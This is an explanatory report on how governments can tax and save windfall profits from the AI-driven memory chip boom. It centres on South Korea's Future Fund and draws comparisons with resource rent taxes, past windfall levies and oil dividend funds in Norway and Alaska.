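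Suppose a small mine costs 100 billion won and brings in 60 billion a year, after running costs, for three years. Its owner needs a return of 10 percent a year. The tax office keeps an account that starts at minus 100 billion. After a year, interest at 10 percent takes the balance to minus 110 billion, and the first receipts bring it back to minus 50 billion. In the second year, interest takes it to minus 55 billion and receipts raise it to plus 5 billion. The owner has now earned 10 percent a year on the whole investment, so tax at 40 percent begins with a payment of 2 billion. In the third year, all 60 billion is rent.

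| Billion won | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow before tax | −100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 49.2 |
| Brown tax, 40 percent | −40 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 19.7 |
| Rent tax account | −100 | −50 | 5 | 60 | |
| Resource rent tax, 40 percent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 19.7 |

The last column divides each sum by 1.1 for each year after the project starts, which gives its value on the starting day. Each tax takes 19.7 billion won, exactly 40 percent of the mine's value of 49.2 billion. The owner keeps the other 60 percent, so a mine that was worth opening without the tax is still worth opening with it.

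A poorer mine brings in 60, 35 and 22 billion won. The account goes from minus 100 to minus 50, then minus 20, then zero, so the owner earns exactly 10 percent and pays no rent tax. An ordinary tax of 25 percent would take about 4 of the 17 billion won that the mine earns above its cost, so the owner would not open the mine.

Failed projects are harder to handle. If the first mine turns out badly and brings in only 30, 30 and 20 billion won, the account ends at minus 43.8 billion, equivalent to minus 32.9 billion in year 0. Under Brown's tax the state bears 40 percent of that loss, but under the resource rent tax the owner bears all of it unless the state pays a refund at the end. Without a tax, an investor who sees an even chance of the rich mine and the failed one expects to gain 8.1 billion won. With a rent tax and no refund, the rich mine is worth only 29.5 billion to the investor, who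 now expects to lose 1.7 billion. The investor drops the project, even though the tax is designed to fall only on rent. With a full refund, the expected gain is 4.9 billion and the project goes ahead.

The interest rate on the account matters almost as much. If it is lower than the return investors need, the tax cuts into quasi-rent. If it is higher, companies gain by leaving old costs in the account to grow. Australia has taxed resource rents from offshore petroleum since the 1980s, and for years it let unused exploration deductions grow at the government bond rate plus 15 percentage points. Large gas exporters built up very large deductions and paid little of the tax.

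### A surprise tax on a boom

Governments usually introduce windfall taxes after prices have risen. By then the factories are already built and will keep running, so a tax on the unexpected profit raises money without reducing current output. This is the strongest economic argument for a windfall tax, but it applies only the first time, because investors will then expect future windfalls to be taxed and factor that into their decisions to build.

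In the example of the two mines, a surprise tax of 40 percent on the rich mine's rent has the same effect as a resource rent tax without refunds. With the same even odds of success and failure, investors would still build unless they thought the tax was more than about 80 percent likely. An occasional windfall tax at a moderate rate may therefore do little harm, but frequent ones would do a lot because investors would come to expect them.

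The problem is worse for memory plants, whose owners count on booms to make up for slumps. After three years of low prices, only 1.1 trillion won of the hypothetical plant's 5 trillion excess in a boom year is rent. A 50 percent windfall tax on the boom year alone would take 2.5 trillion, more than twice the rent. If the law let the owner deduct the earlier shortfall first, the tax would take 0.55 trillion.

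### Forecasts and receipts

Norway comes closest to Brown's tax. Oil and gas companies pay the ordinary 22 percent corporate tax and a special tax that brings the total to 78 percent. Since 2022 they have deducted investments immediately when calculating the special tax, and the state pays them the tax value of their losses every year. When European gas prices rose in 2022, the state's net income from petroleum, which includes profits from fields it partly owns, reached about 1.3 trillion kroner, more than four times the 2021 figure. The increase required no new tax law. Companies have kept investing at this rate, although a temporary tax break in 2020, which critics thought far too generous, encouraged much of the latest round of projects.

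The American windfall profit tax on crude oil, which President Jimmy Carter signed in April 1980, was based on price rather than profit. Producers paid between 30 and 70 percent of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price, whatever the barrel had cost to produce. Oil prices then fell for most of the decade. Salvatore Lazzari, in a 2006 report for the Congressional Research Service, found that the tax raised about $80 billion, compared with a projection of $393 billion. He estimated that the tax, which did not apply to imported oil, lowered domestic production by between 1.2 and 8 percent and increased dependence on imports. Congress repealed it in 1988.

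Australia proposed a well-designed tax on mining profits but weakened it after the industry campaigned against it. In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's government announced a 40 percent tax on mining profits above the government bond rate and promised to bear 40 percent of any losses. Mining companies said that neither they nor their banks could rely on a future government to pay its share of losses. The industry spent about A$22 million on advertising in under two months, and Rudd's party replaced him as prime minister in June. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker tax with the three biggest miners, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata. It covered only iron ore and coal, at an effective rate of 22.5 percent, and let companies deduct the market value of their existing mines. Since that value already reflected the boom, the deduction left most of the excess profit untaxed. The tax raised about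 A$200 million in its first year, compared with the A$3 billion the government had expected, and a new government repealed it in 2014.

Britain added a 25 percent levy on North Sea oil and gas profits in May 2022, on top of the existing 40 percent, and later raised the total to 78 percent. At first the government let firms save 91 pence in tax for every pound they invested in new fields. Because the state covered almost the whole cost but took only 65 percent of the profit, some poor projects became worth doing. In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected the levy to raise about £40 billion over six years, but energy prices fell within months. The levy will now last until 2030. The government has said it will then introduce a permanent charge that applies only when prices pass a set level, so investors will know the rule before they drill.

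The European Union required its members to collect at least 33 percent of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120 percent of their 2018–2021 average, for 2022, 2023 or both. Italy had already passed a levy on the growth in the balance between a company's taxable sales and purchases, as recorded for value-added tax, rather than on profit. Many firms refused to pay, and the government collected about €1 billion by the first deadline, compared with the roughly €4 billion it had expected. Italy's constitutional court later struck down part of the tax.

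| Revenue | Forecast | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| US crude oil tax, 1980–88 | $393 billion | about $80 billion |
| Australian mining tax, first year | A$3 billion | about A$0.2 billion |
| Italian energy levy, first instalment | about €4 billion | about €1 billion |
| British energy levy | about £40 billion over six years | roughly £6 billion in the first two |
| Norwegian petroleum income, 2022 | under 300 billion kroner | about 1,300 billion kroner |
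| South Korean taxes, 2026 | 390 trillion won | 479 trillion won (September estimate) |

The special taxes raised less than forecast, while the taxes that existed before the boom raised far more. Much of this is due to timing, because politicians pass windfall taxes when prices are near their peak, rely on forecasts made then, and collect the taxes afterwards. A South Korean windfall tax passed in 2027 would run the same risk, and the fall in chip shares since June suggests that investors think so too.

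The 2022 IMF study *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*, by Thomas Baunsgaard and Nate Vernon, advises against temporary windfall taxes and recommends a permanent tax on the rent from fossil-fuel extraction. *Excess Profit Taxes*, an IMF study from the same year by Shafik Hebous, Dinar Prihardini and Vernon, reviews the taxes that many countries imposed in the two world wars and considers a modern version for all industries. It estimates that a 10 percent tax on multinationals' excess profits, calculated from each group's worldwide accounts, would raise an amount equal to about 16 percent of existing corporate tax revenue. This second proposal is more useful for taxing chip companies because it is not limited to businesses that extract natural resources.

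### Are chip profits like oil rents?

Most of this experience concerns oil and minerals, which differ from chips most in location. An oil company can't move the oil field, so it accepts a tax on the rent as long as something remains, but a chipmaker can choose where to build its next plant. Suppose the project worth 49.2 billion won in South Korea would be worth 35 billion abroad, untaxed. A 40 percent rent tax leaves 29.5 billion at home, so the company goes abroad, even though the project would still be profitable in South Korea. The highest rate that keeps it at home is about 29 percent. A rent tax is neutral only on the part of the rent that the company can't earn elsewhere.

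However, other governments tax profits too. If the foreign country takes 25 percent of the project's value, South Korea can take up to about 47 percent before the company leaves. Foreign subsidies lower that limit. The United States offers a tax credit of 35 percent on chip plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026, compared with 20 percent in South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix already run memory plants in China, so their threat to build abroad is credible, but engineers, suppliers and existing plants tie a large part of their production to South Korea. In mid-2026 the two companies promised to invest a combined 4,755 trillion won in chips and AI infrastructure in support of the government's regional policy, according to *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026). If only a tenth of that went on qualifying equipment before South Korea's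 credit expires, the credit would cost the state about 95 trillion won. A government paying that much can fairly ask for a larger share of the boom profits in return, provided that it announces this before the companies commit the money.

The other big difference is that memory chips, unlike ore, have to be invented. SK hynix developed HBM by funding research for years before it had a large market, and other lines of research failed. As in the case of the two mines, taxing the successes without relief for the failures would make the next risky project less attractive. A rent tax can allow for this by letting a firm deduct all its research spending immediately, including on failed projects, and carry unused deductions forward with interest. The state already pays at least 30 percent of chip research costs through the tax credit. But the reward for invention can't explain the higher price of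 ordinary server memory, a decades-old product.

The most common objection in Seoul was that a normal level of profit is hard to choose. In *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026), an unnamed chip-industry official asks how much gain is normal and who would set the standard. Jung Heung-jun, a labour expert at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, points out that officials are using "excess profit" for any profit far above a company's own past results, and that nobody has settled whether to count operating or net profit. The labour ministry says it does not want to fix a definition in advance.

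For 2026 alone, the choice of base year matters less than this debate suggests. The two firms' excess operating profit is about 547 trillion won measured against 2025, and about 640 trillion measured against 2023, when SK hynix's heavy losses cancelled out Samsung's small profit. Either way, the great majority of the profit is excess. The choice matters more for later years and for growing firms. If the owner of the invented plant builds a second one and memory sells at 25,000 won, the new plant adds 0.5 trillion won of operating profit a year. All of that is part of the ordinary return, but a tax based on past profit would treat it as a windfall.

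A resource rent tax avoids the problem of choosing a base year, because it compares profit with the money invested. But it requires a value for existing plants on the day it starts. Australia used market value and collected almost nothing. In South Korea, using the June 2026 market value would also have wiped out the tax, while using the original cost would ignore past losses. The fairest starting value is probably the original cost plus interest, minus what the plants have earned since, though the two companies would have to reconstruct years of accounts and would dispute the figures.

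American proposals mostly avoid measuring rent. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans from progressives, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, to tax AI tokens (the small units of text that models process) or data centres' electricity use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for federal, state and local government, including a windfall profits tax. A tax on tokens or electricity is easier to collect than a windfall profits tax, but unprofitable companies would also pay it, and it would mostly miss the chip and memory makers, whose profits are the largest.

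### Revenue shares and equity stakes

The Trump administration has found ways to take money from chip companies without a new tax. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Lawyers objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export-control law forbids charging for licences. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips, so there was little revenue to share.

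In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The administration turned this into a tariff the next month. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The government can therefore charge the 25 percent when they enter the country, which avoids the ban on export taxes. The tariff had raised little by February 2026, when Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

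A charge on revenue is a crude way to tax rent because it ignores costs. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, a 25 percent charge takes a third of the gross profit on each chip. At a margin of 40 percent it would take more than 60 percent, and a seller with a margin below 25 percent would lose money on every sale. Nvidia can afford the charge, but a similar one would have been ruinous for a memory maker in 2023. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that security officials might prefer to stop.

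In August 2025 the US government took 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive in federal grants and a defence contract. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $16 billion. Intel was losing money and had largely missed the demand for AI processors when the government bought in, so the gain came from Intel's partial recovery and had little to do with the profits of Nvidia or the memory makers.

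An equity stake works much like Brown's tax, though. The state puts up part of the money and takes the same proportion of any profit or loss. South Korea could ask for shares in return for its investment credit. If it put 2 trillion won into the hypothetical plant as a shareholder, it would own a fifth of it. In a boom year, when the plant earns about 4.1 trillion won after corporate tax, the state would get about 0.8 trillion on top of the tax. Under the present credit, it gets only the tax. But the companies would lose a subsidy, and some plants are worth building only with the credit.

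Taiwan has tested public shareholding the longest. Its government put up almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant, and a state fund still owns about 6 percent of the company. The fund has gained from the AI boom as a shareholder, without a windfall tax or a dispute over what counts as normal profit.

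## Saving the windfall in a public fund

South Korea expects to collect most of its extra chip tax within two or three years, but the pensions, schools and research it could pay for will need money for decades. A public fund can spread the money over that time. Whether the fund protects the country from a slump depends on how much the government may withdraw each year and what the fund may buy.

### Why save a temporary gain

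A government that spends a windfall as it arrives has to cut back when the windfall ends. It can't easily dismiss teachers it hired during a boom two years earlier. Swings in memory chip prices make this a danger in South Korea, where corporate tax revenue fell by two-fifths between 2022 and 2024.

Heavy spending at home can also hurt other industries. If the state spends chip taxes on building and public services, wages rise, and shipyards have to pay welders more even though foreign buyers pay no more for ships. Chipmakers also convert dollars into won to pay their taxes, which strengthens the won and makes Korean cars more expensive abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble that gas exports caused Dutch manufacturers in the 1970s. A fund that buys foreign assets has to sell won for dollars, which offsets some of the upward pressure on the won. In November 2026 the International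 Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Korea's economy would grow 3.9 percent that year and urged the government and central bank to contain demand, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026).

The third reason is fairness to people who will be working after the boom. The Canadian economist John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a country can keep its consumption from ever falling by investing all the rent from a resource that is running out in lasting capital, such as machines, buildings and skills. Chips don't run out as oil does, but the rent from a chip shortage is also temporary.

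Suppose a government saves 100 trillion won in a fund that earns 3 percent a year after inflation. It can then withdraw 3 trillion won a year, in today's money, forever. If it withdraws even slightly more than that every year, the fund will eventually run out.

| Trillion won in today's money | First payment | Fund after 10 years | After 25 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion every year | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
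| 4 trillion every year | 4 | 89 | 64 | 25 |
| 4 percent of the fund's current value | 4 | 90 | 78 | 67 |

A fixed yearly payment of 4 trillion empties the fund in its 47th year. Under the percentage rule the fund never runs out, but the payment falls to 2.7 trillion after 40 years. If the fund earned 4 percent, a 4 percent withdrawal could also continue forever, so the choice between the two rates depends on expected investment returns.

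### Save, invest at home or spend?

In *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* (2011), a theoretical study of developing countries with natural resources, Rick van der Ploeg and Anthony Venables argue that a poor country should let people consume more now and use the rest of its windfall to pay off debt and build up capital at home, rather than save it abroad. Such a country is short of capital, pays high interest on its foreign debt and expects future generations to be richer than its present citizens. If it borrows at 10 percent, repaying 100 of debt saves 10 a year in interest, while the same 100 in a foreign fund might earn 4.

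South Korea is rich and borrows at about 4 percent, so this case for putting off saving is weak there. Its population is also ageing. The number of Koreans aged 3 to 17 fell by a third between 2010 and 2025, and this smaller generation will have to support more pensioners. The state should still fund a project at home if it earns more than the 4 percent saved by repaying debt, but only if companies wouldn't have paid for it themselves, and South Korean chipmakers have plenty of money.

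### Norway's fund

Norway set up its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. All of the state's net income from petroleum goes into the fund, including its very high taxes on oil companies and the profits from its own stakes in fields. Parliament then withdraws enough to cover the gap between spending and other revenue, so petroleum money adds to the fund on balance only when the whole budget is in surplus.

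Since 2001 a spending rule has limited this gap, on average over several years, to the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. They may take out more in a recession and should take out less in a boom. The rule is a political commitment that any parliament could abandon, but the main parties have kept to it for 25 years.

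Norway's fund invests only abroad, mostly in shares. Investing abroad keeps the money from overheating a small economy and stops ministers from using the fund to rescue Norwegian companies. It also keeps the fund from losing value along with the country's main industry when the oil price falls. At the end of 2025 the fund held about 21 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion), or close to 3.8 million kroner for each Norwegian. More than half of the total came from investment returns.

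Norway's model has weaknesses. Three percent of the fund pays for about a quarter of government spending, and critics say the money has made governments careless about what they buy. Holding shares worldwide also exposes the fund to the AI boom. Its managers estimated in 2025 that a collapse in AI shares could cut its value by about a third.

### How South Korea's Future Fund works

Presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik announced the Future Fund on 5 July 2026, according to *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026). The budget ministry published the rules on 21 August, the cabinet approved the plan on 1 September, and the National Assembly passed it on 2 December, the legal deadline for the budget.

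The ministry separates excess tax revenue, which is revenue above its own forecast, from "windfall revenue", which is revenue it expects to collect above the long-term trend because of a big change such as a chip boom. It bases the trend on the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years, according to *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026). If revenue normally grows by 6 percent and last year's normal level was 400 trillion won, the benchmark is 424 trillion. If the ministry then forecasts 580 trillion, 156 trillion goes to the fund. If revenue dropped to 400 trillion the year after, the benchmark would be 449 trillion and the government could withdraw 49 trillion from the fund.

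The boom can distort this benchmark. National tax revenue grew by about 5.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, and by about 7 percent a year from 2016 to 2026. If the ministry includes boom years in the average, the "normal" level rises, so the fund receives less and the government can withdraw more.

The September draft provided for a fund of 162.3 trillion won, of which 158.5 trillion was windfall revenue. The ministry then added 39.2 trillion of excess tax revenue from 2026, bringing the total to 201.5 trillion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

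| Trillion won | September draft | December budget |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes in 2027 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Reserves | 104.4 | 129.2 |
| Less new borrowing, and other transfers | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 |

임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, divides the 38.97 trillion won for programmes into 13.7 trillion for "growth engines", 9.8 trillion for the regions, 9.0 trillion for education and talent, and 6.4 trillion for young people. The September draft included 4.7 trillion won for advanced AI, 100 billion for water supply at a chip complex in the south-west, full scholarships at regional universities, and 15 billion for building hotels, according to Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026).

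여 (2026) reports in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* that, according to Assembly committee staff, 40 percent of the draft's programme money went to existing projects that were moved into the fund, and 43 percent went to entirely new ones. The growth account included 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the state power company used to cover. The draft also allocated 1.6 trillion won more to cash support than to AI, according to 임 and 이 (2026) in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*. The Assembly later moved child allowances and grants for births and marriages to the ordinary budget.

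Under the reform, local governments and schools lose their automatic share of tax revenue from the boom. Since 1972, local education offices have received a fixed percentage of domestic tax revenue, most recently 20.79 percent, and local governments get 19.24 percent. On 158.5 trillion won, those shares would have come to about 33 trillion and 30 trillion won. The reform ties school funding to economic growth and the number of children, and excludes the fund's money from the calculation of local government grants. The fund's education and regional accounts return about 19 trillion won, but ministers decide what that money is for. The government cites falling pupil numbers and promises that the total education grant will never fall from one year to the next. Education superintendents want the old percentage restored.

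### The compromise in the National Assembly

The conservative opposition, the People Power Party, wanted to use the money to repay government debt and feared that ministers could spend from the fund without parliament's approval. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the final deal kept the fund but cut from 30 to 20 percent the share of each main spending item that the government may change on its own, and allowed reserves to be used to redeem government bonds.

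Twenty percent of planned spending is about 7.8 trillion won, more than the whole youth account, but the government may move money only between existing programmes. Some in the ruling party hope to start a nationwide cash payment this way with their proposed K-Bonus. Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, reports a fiscal researcher's view that the government could not do so. Ministers could move the reserves to the general budget, but they would need the Assembly's approval to spend them on something new.

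No rule like Norway's limits how much the fund spends each year. A permanent fund of 129 trillion won earning 3 percent after inflation could pay out 3.9 trillion a year, a tenth of planned spending for 2027. The Assembly's budget office expects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. Without new revenue, the reserves would last a little over three years if spending stayed at 39 trillion won a year.

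The first budget already shows how hard it is to keep the money for a slump. The Assembly added a net 4.1 trillion won to the government's spending plans and took it from the fund's reserves. Some of the additions, such as childcare fees and allowances for veterans, will cost money every year.

### Borrowing in order to save

In late November, 52 members of economic and fiscal societies criticized the draft because the state would borrow 100.1 trillion won for its general budget while putting 104.4 trillion into reserves. Kim Woo-cheol, head of the Korean public finance association, called it a reservoir built with debt. The economists noted that new government bonds cost an average of 4.07 percent, while the government used a 3.85 percent return as an illustration. At those rates, the state would earn about 5.0 trillion won a year on the final reserves of 129 trillion and pay about 5.3 trillion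 in avoidable interest.

A loss of 0.3 trillion won a year is about 5,500 won for each resident, a modest price for insurance against a slump. Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal adviser, replied that the reserves are financial assets and that critics were counting the debt without them. He is right about the accounting, since the official budget balance, which excludes pension funds, treats money moved into the reserves as still belonging to the state. By that measure, the September budget had a deficit of 0.1 percent of GDP, down from 3.9 percent in 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*.

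But the same figure reveals a bigger problem, which is that the state as a whole saves nothing in South Korea's best year ever for tax revenue. Without the windfall of 158.5 trillion won, the same spending would have produced a deficit of about 5 percent of GDP. Norway's fund would have received nothing in such a year, because the government would have needed all the boom money to balance its budget. The Future Fund appears to save a large sum only because the general budget borrows almost as much.

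The government's best argument for a fund is that ministers could draw on it at once when tax revenue falls, without selling bonds in the middle of a crisis. Vice finance minister Jo Yong-beom says money in the general budget has to be spent within the year, so he wants a fund that stores revenue like a dam. The IMF welcomed the buffer but warned against using volatile revenue for permanent spending. Paying off debt provides much of the same protection, since a state with less debt can borrow more later. If all 129 trillion won had gone to reducing borrowing, debt in 2027 would be about 44 percent of GDP instead of 48.

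Lee Sang-min, of the Center for Fiscal Reform, raises a different objection in Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026). Revenue above the forecast goes into the fund, so he fears that officials will deliberately forecast too low. The concern applies mainly to the 39 trillion won of excess tax revenue, because a low forecast reduces the windfall part, which the ministry calculates from the forecast.

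### Betting twice on chips

South Korea already depends on memory prices for tax revenue, jobs and exports, and its state pension fund owns roughly 7 percent of both Samsung and SK hynix. If the Future Fund puts chip taxes into more chip and AI projects at home, a fall in memory prices would hurt all of these and the Future Fund at the same time.

Suppose chip taxes bring in 125 trillion won in a boom and 15 trillion in a slump, and the state has saved 100 trillion. Those savings might grow to 150 trillion in a boom and shrink to 50 trillion in a slump if the state invested them in Korean chip assets. They might be worth 105 trillion either way if it invested them in a mix of foreign bonds and shares outside the chip industry.

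| Trillion won the state can call on | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chip taxes plus savings in Korean chip assets | 275 | 65 |
| Chip taxes plus savings in other assets abroad | 230 | 120 |

A fund invested in chip assets would be worth more during the boom than one invested elsewhere, but little more than half as much in the slump, when the state needs the money.

How far the Future Fund does this depends on its reserves, which are much larger than its growth account. The government has said that a specialist agency will manage the reserves, and its 3.85 percent illustration suggests they will be mostly in bonds. *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"* (박, 2026) reports that Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, fears that taxpayers' money will go into risky assets. A ban on buying Korean chip shares would remove much of this risk, and the fund could still do everything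 the government says it wants from it.

The programme money is weighted towards the same industry. The government's three "megaprojects", which the fund helps to pay for, centre on chips, robots and other machines that use AI, and data centres. The budget minister, Park Hong-geun, defends the plan, saying the country should use the money actively to prepare for future growth, and not merely to keep its accounts healthy, according to Prokerala's *Chip boom* (2026). Rivals are subsidising chip plants heavily, and a country that stops investing for five years might never catch up. The fund will also spread some of its spending across seven other sectors, including small nuclear reactors, quantum technology and advanced biology, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026).

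A fair test for public funding is whether companies would pay for a project anyway. SK hynix has plenty of cash, so it doesn't need public money for a plant. Public money is better suited to a water supply or basic research that many firms can use, because no single company could collect the benefits. Ministers also have reasons for choosing projects that are largely unrelated to returns. The south-west, where the fund will pay for water at a new chip complex, is the ruling party's stronghold. The choice may be sensible, but Norway's ministers couldn't make it with their fund's money, because that fund can't invest at home.

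### The finance ministry's sovereign wealth fund

The finance ministry has been planning a separate sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It announced the idea in December 2025, with Singapore's state investment company Temasek as a model, and in January 2026 proposed starting capital of 20 trillion won. The capital would come from assets the state already owns, including company shares that heirs have handed over to pay inheritance tax.

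The budget ministry's Future Fund collects tax revenue, pays for public programmes and holds reserves for bad years. The sovereign wealth fund would buy stakes in companies to earn a return, but it would be no safer from a chip slump if it invested heavily at home, as Temasek does. South Korea also has an older state investor, Korea Investment Corporation, which has invested part of the country's foreign reserves abroad since 2005. Investing abroad protects it as it does Norway's fund, but it receives no chip taxes.

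### Filling a fund with shares

A government can also fill a fund by taking company shares instead of cash. The companies keep their cash to spend on new plants or models, and the public gains if the shares rise in value. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay it 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and the fund would make payments to every adult citizen.

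If a company issued new shares at that rate, the fund would own half of it after 28 years. Altman's tax would also fall on companies that lose money but have a high share price, as many AI developers do, whereas Sweden's Meidner plan took a share of profit and so would have taken nothing from them. An investor who needs a return of 8 percent would have to find a company that earns 10.7 percent, so the tax would fall on quasi-rent as well as rent.

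AI companies have since returned to the idea in vaguer terms. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if the technology changed the economy very quickly. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how companies and government would supply the initial money, so it is unclear who would pay for the fund. Companies that expect windfall taxes have an interest in a fund whose terms they would help write.

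Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September 2025. AI companies would pay into it, and the money would go to retraining workers and to energy and other infrastructure. His plan is closer to a special charge on the industry than to public ownership, because the fund would spend its money rather than hold shares for the long term.

Shares can lose value after a government receives them, whereas it keeps tax it has already collected. If the South Korean state had received SK hynix shares at their June peak, they would have lost almost half their value by 19 August. A government that owns part of a few AI companies also profits when they do well, which gives it a reason to regulate them lightly. The big advantage of shares over corporate tax is that they gain value from profits a company earns anywhere in the world, including those it books in low-tax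 countries.

A government can buy shares in AI hardware companies without a new law or a domestic AI company. Norway's fund owns more than 1 percent of Nvidia, which it bought on the open market with oil money.

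## What dividends from oil and minerals have done

Norwegians own their oil fund together, but none of them receives a payment from it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its own oil fund's earnings since 1982. Iran and Mongolia made payments much larger relative to people's incomes, but Iran let inflation destroy most of the payments' value, and Mongolia stopped paying adults after two and a half years.

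### The argument for equal shares

Thomas Paine wrote in *Agrarian Justice* (1795) that the earth was originally common property, so landowners owed compensation to everybody else. Segal (2009), in *How Resource Revenues can Halve Global Poverty*, applies this to oil and minerals. Once companies have received a fair payment for extraction, the remaining revenue is rent that no individual earned. Segal would divide it equally among a country's citizens, without conditions.

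Equal shares raise the smallest incomes by the largest proportion. In India in 2005, each person's share would have been only $2.60 a month, but that would have bought about as much in a village as $10 would in the United States. In those terms, a villager living on $30 a month would have had $40, just over the poverty line of $38. If the government then took 4.2 percent of everyone's income to replace the lost revenue, the villager would still have had $38.30.

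Segal estimated that a dividend paid from resource rents in every developing country would have cut the number of people in extreme poverty in 2005 from 1.33 billion to 600 million, or to 741 million if the poor also paid taxes to replace the lost government revenue. Segal's *Resource Rents, Redistribution, and Halving Global Poverty* (2011) gives reductions of 27 to 66 percent between 2000 and 2006, depending on the year and the assumptions. These figures assume that every payment reaches its recipient. Two-thirds of the reduction would have come from Brazil, China, India, Pakistan and South Africa, where resource rents were less than 6 percent of national income, so a dividend could reduce poverty even in countries that aren't rich in oil.

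The second argument is that officials waste the money if they keep it. *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian, 2003) makes this case for Nigeria, which earned about $350 billion from oil (in 1995 prices) over 35 years. Income per head was no higher in 2000 than in 1965, and the share of people living on less than a dollar a day rose from 36 percent in 1970 to almost 70 percent. The government had put much of the money into public factories, and about two-thirds of manufacturing capacity stood idle. The paper also compares 71 countries and finds that oil and minerals slowed growth by weakening the rule of law, while food and farm exports did not have this effect.

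Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed giving every Nigerian adult a constitutional right to an equal share of oil revenue, worth about $760 a year at local purchasing power. The government would have to raise taxes to pay for its services, as governments without oil do. They excluded children so that parents wouldn't gain by having more. They also rejected a savings fund, because officials who had plundered the oil revenue could plunder the fund too. They suggested leaving oil in the ground as a safer way to save.

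*Oil to Cash* (Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz 2015), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, sets out a plan for resource dividends. Governments would collect resource revenue in a separate fund, pay dividends by a published rule, and tax part of them back. In its example, a country of 10 million people receives $1 billion. Half goes to the budget and half to citizens, who get $50 each and pay back $10 in tax. The tax is meant to give citizens a reason to ask how the government spends their money.

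### Alaska's fund and the old formula

In 1969 Alaska received about $900 million for oil drilling rights on its northern coast, and legislators quickly spent it. In response, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The first deposit was $734,000, and by June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

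The legislature first planned to pay people more for each year they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down. In 1982 the state paid everyone $1,000 instead. Adults and children get the same amount once they have lived in Alaska for a year, and foreigners with permanent residence qualify too.

For more than thirty years a formula set the dividend. The state took 21 percent of the fund's total earnings over five years, halved it and divided the result equally among everyone eligible. The total paid out was roughly half of an average year's earnings. If the fund earned an average of $5 billion a year, 600,000 people would get about $4,400 each. The fund invests around the world, and by 2016 a year's oil revenue added only 0.6 percent to its value, so the dividend depended on five years of investment results and hardly at all on the current price of oil.

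### The dividend and the state budget

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and paid for its government mostly with oil revenue. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state ran large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend formula does not oblige legislators to pay.

Since 2018 a different rule has limited how much the legislature should take from the fund each year. The limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average market value over five years, so an average of $80 billion would allow $4 billion. The rule doesn't divide the money between the dividend and public services, so legislators argue about the split every year.

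| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature, with $662 of energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature, with $298 of energy relief |
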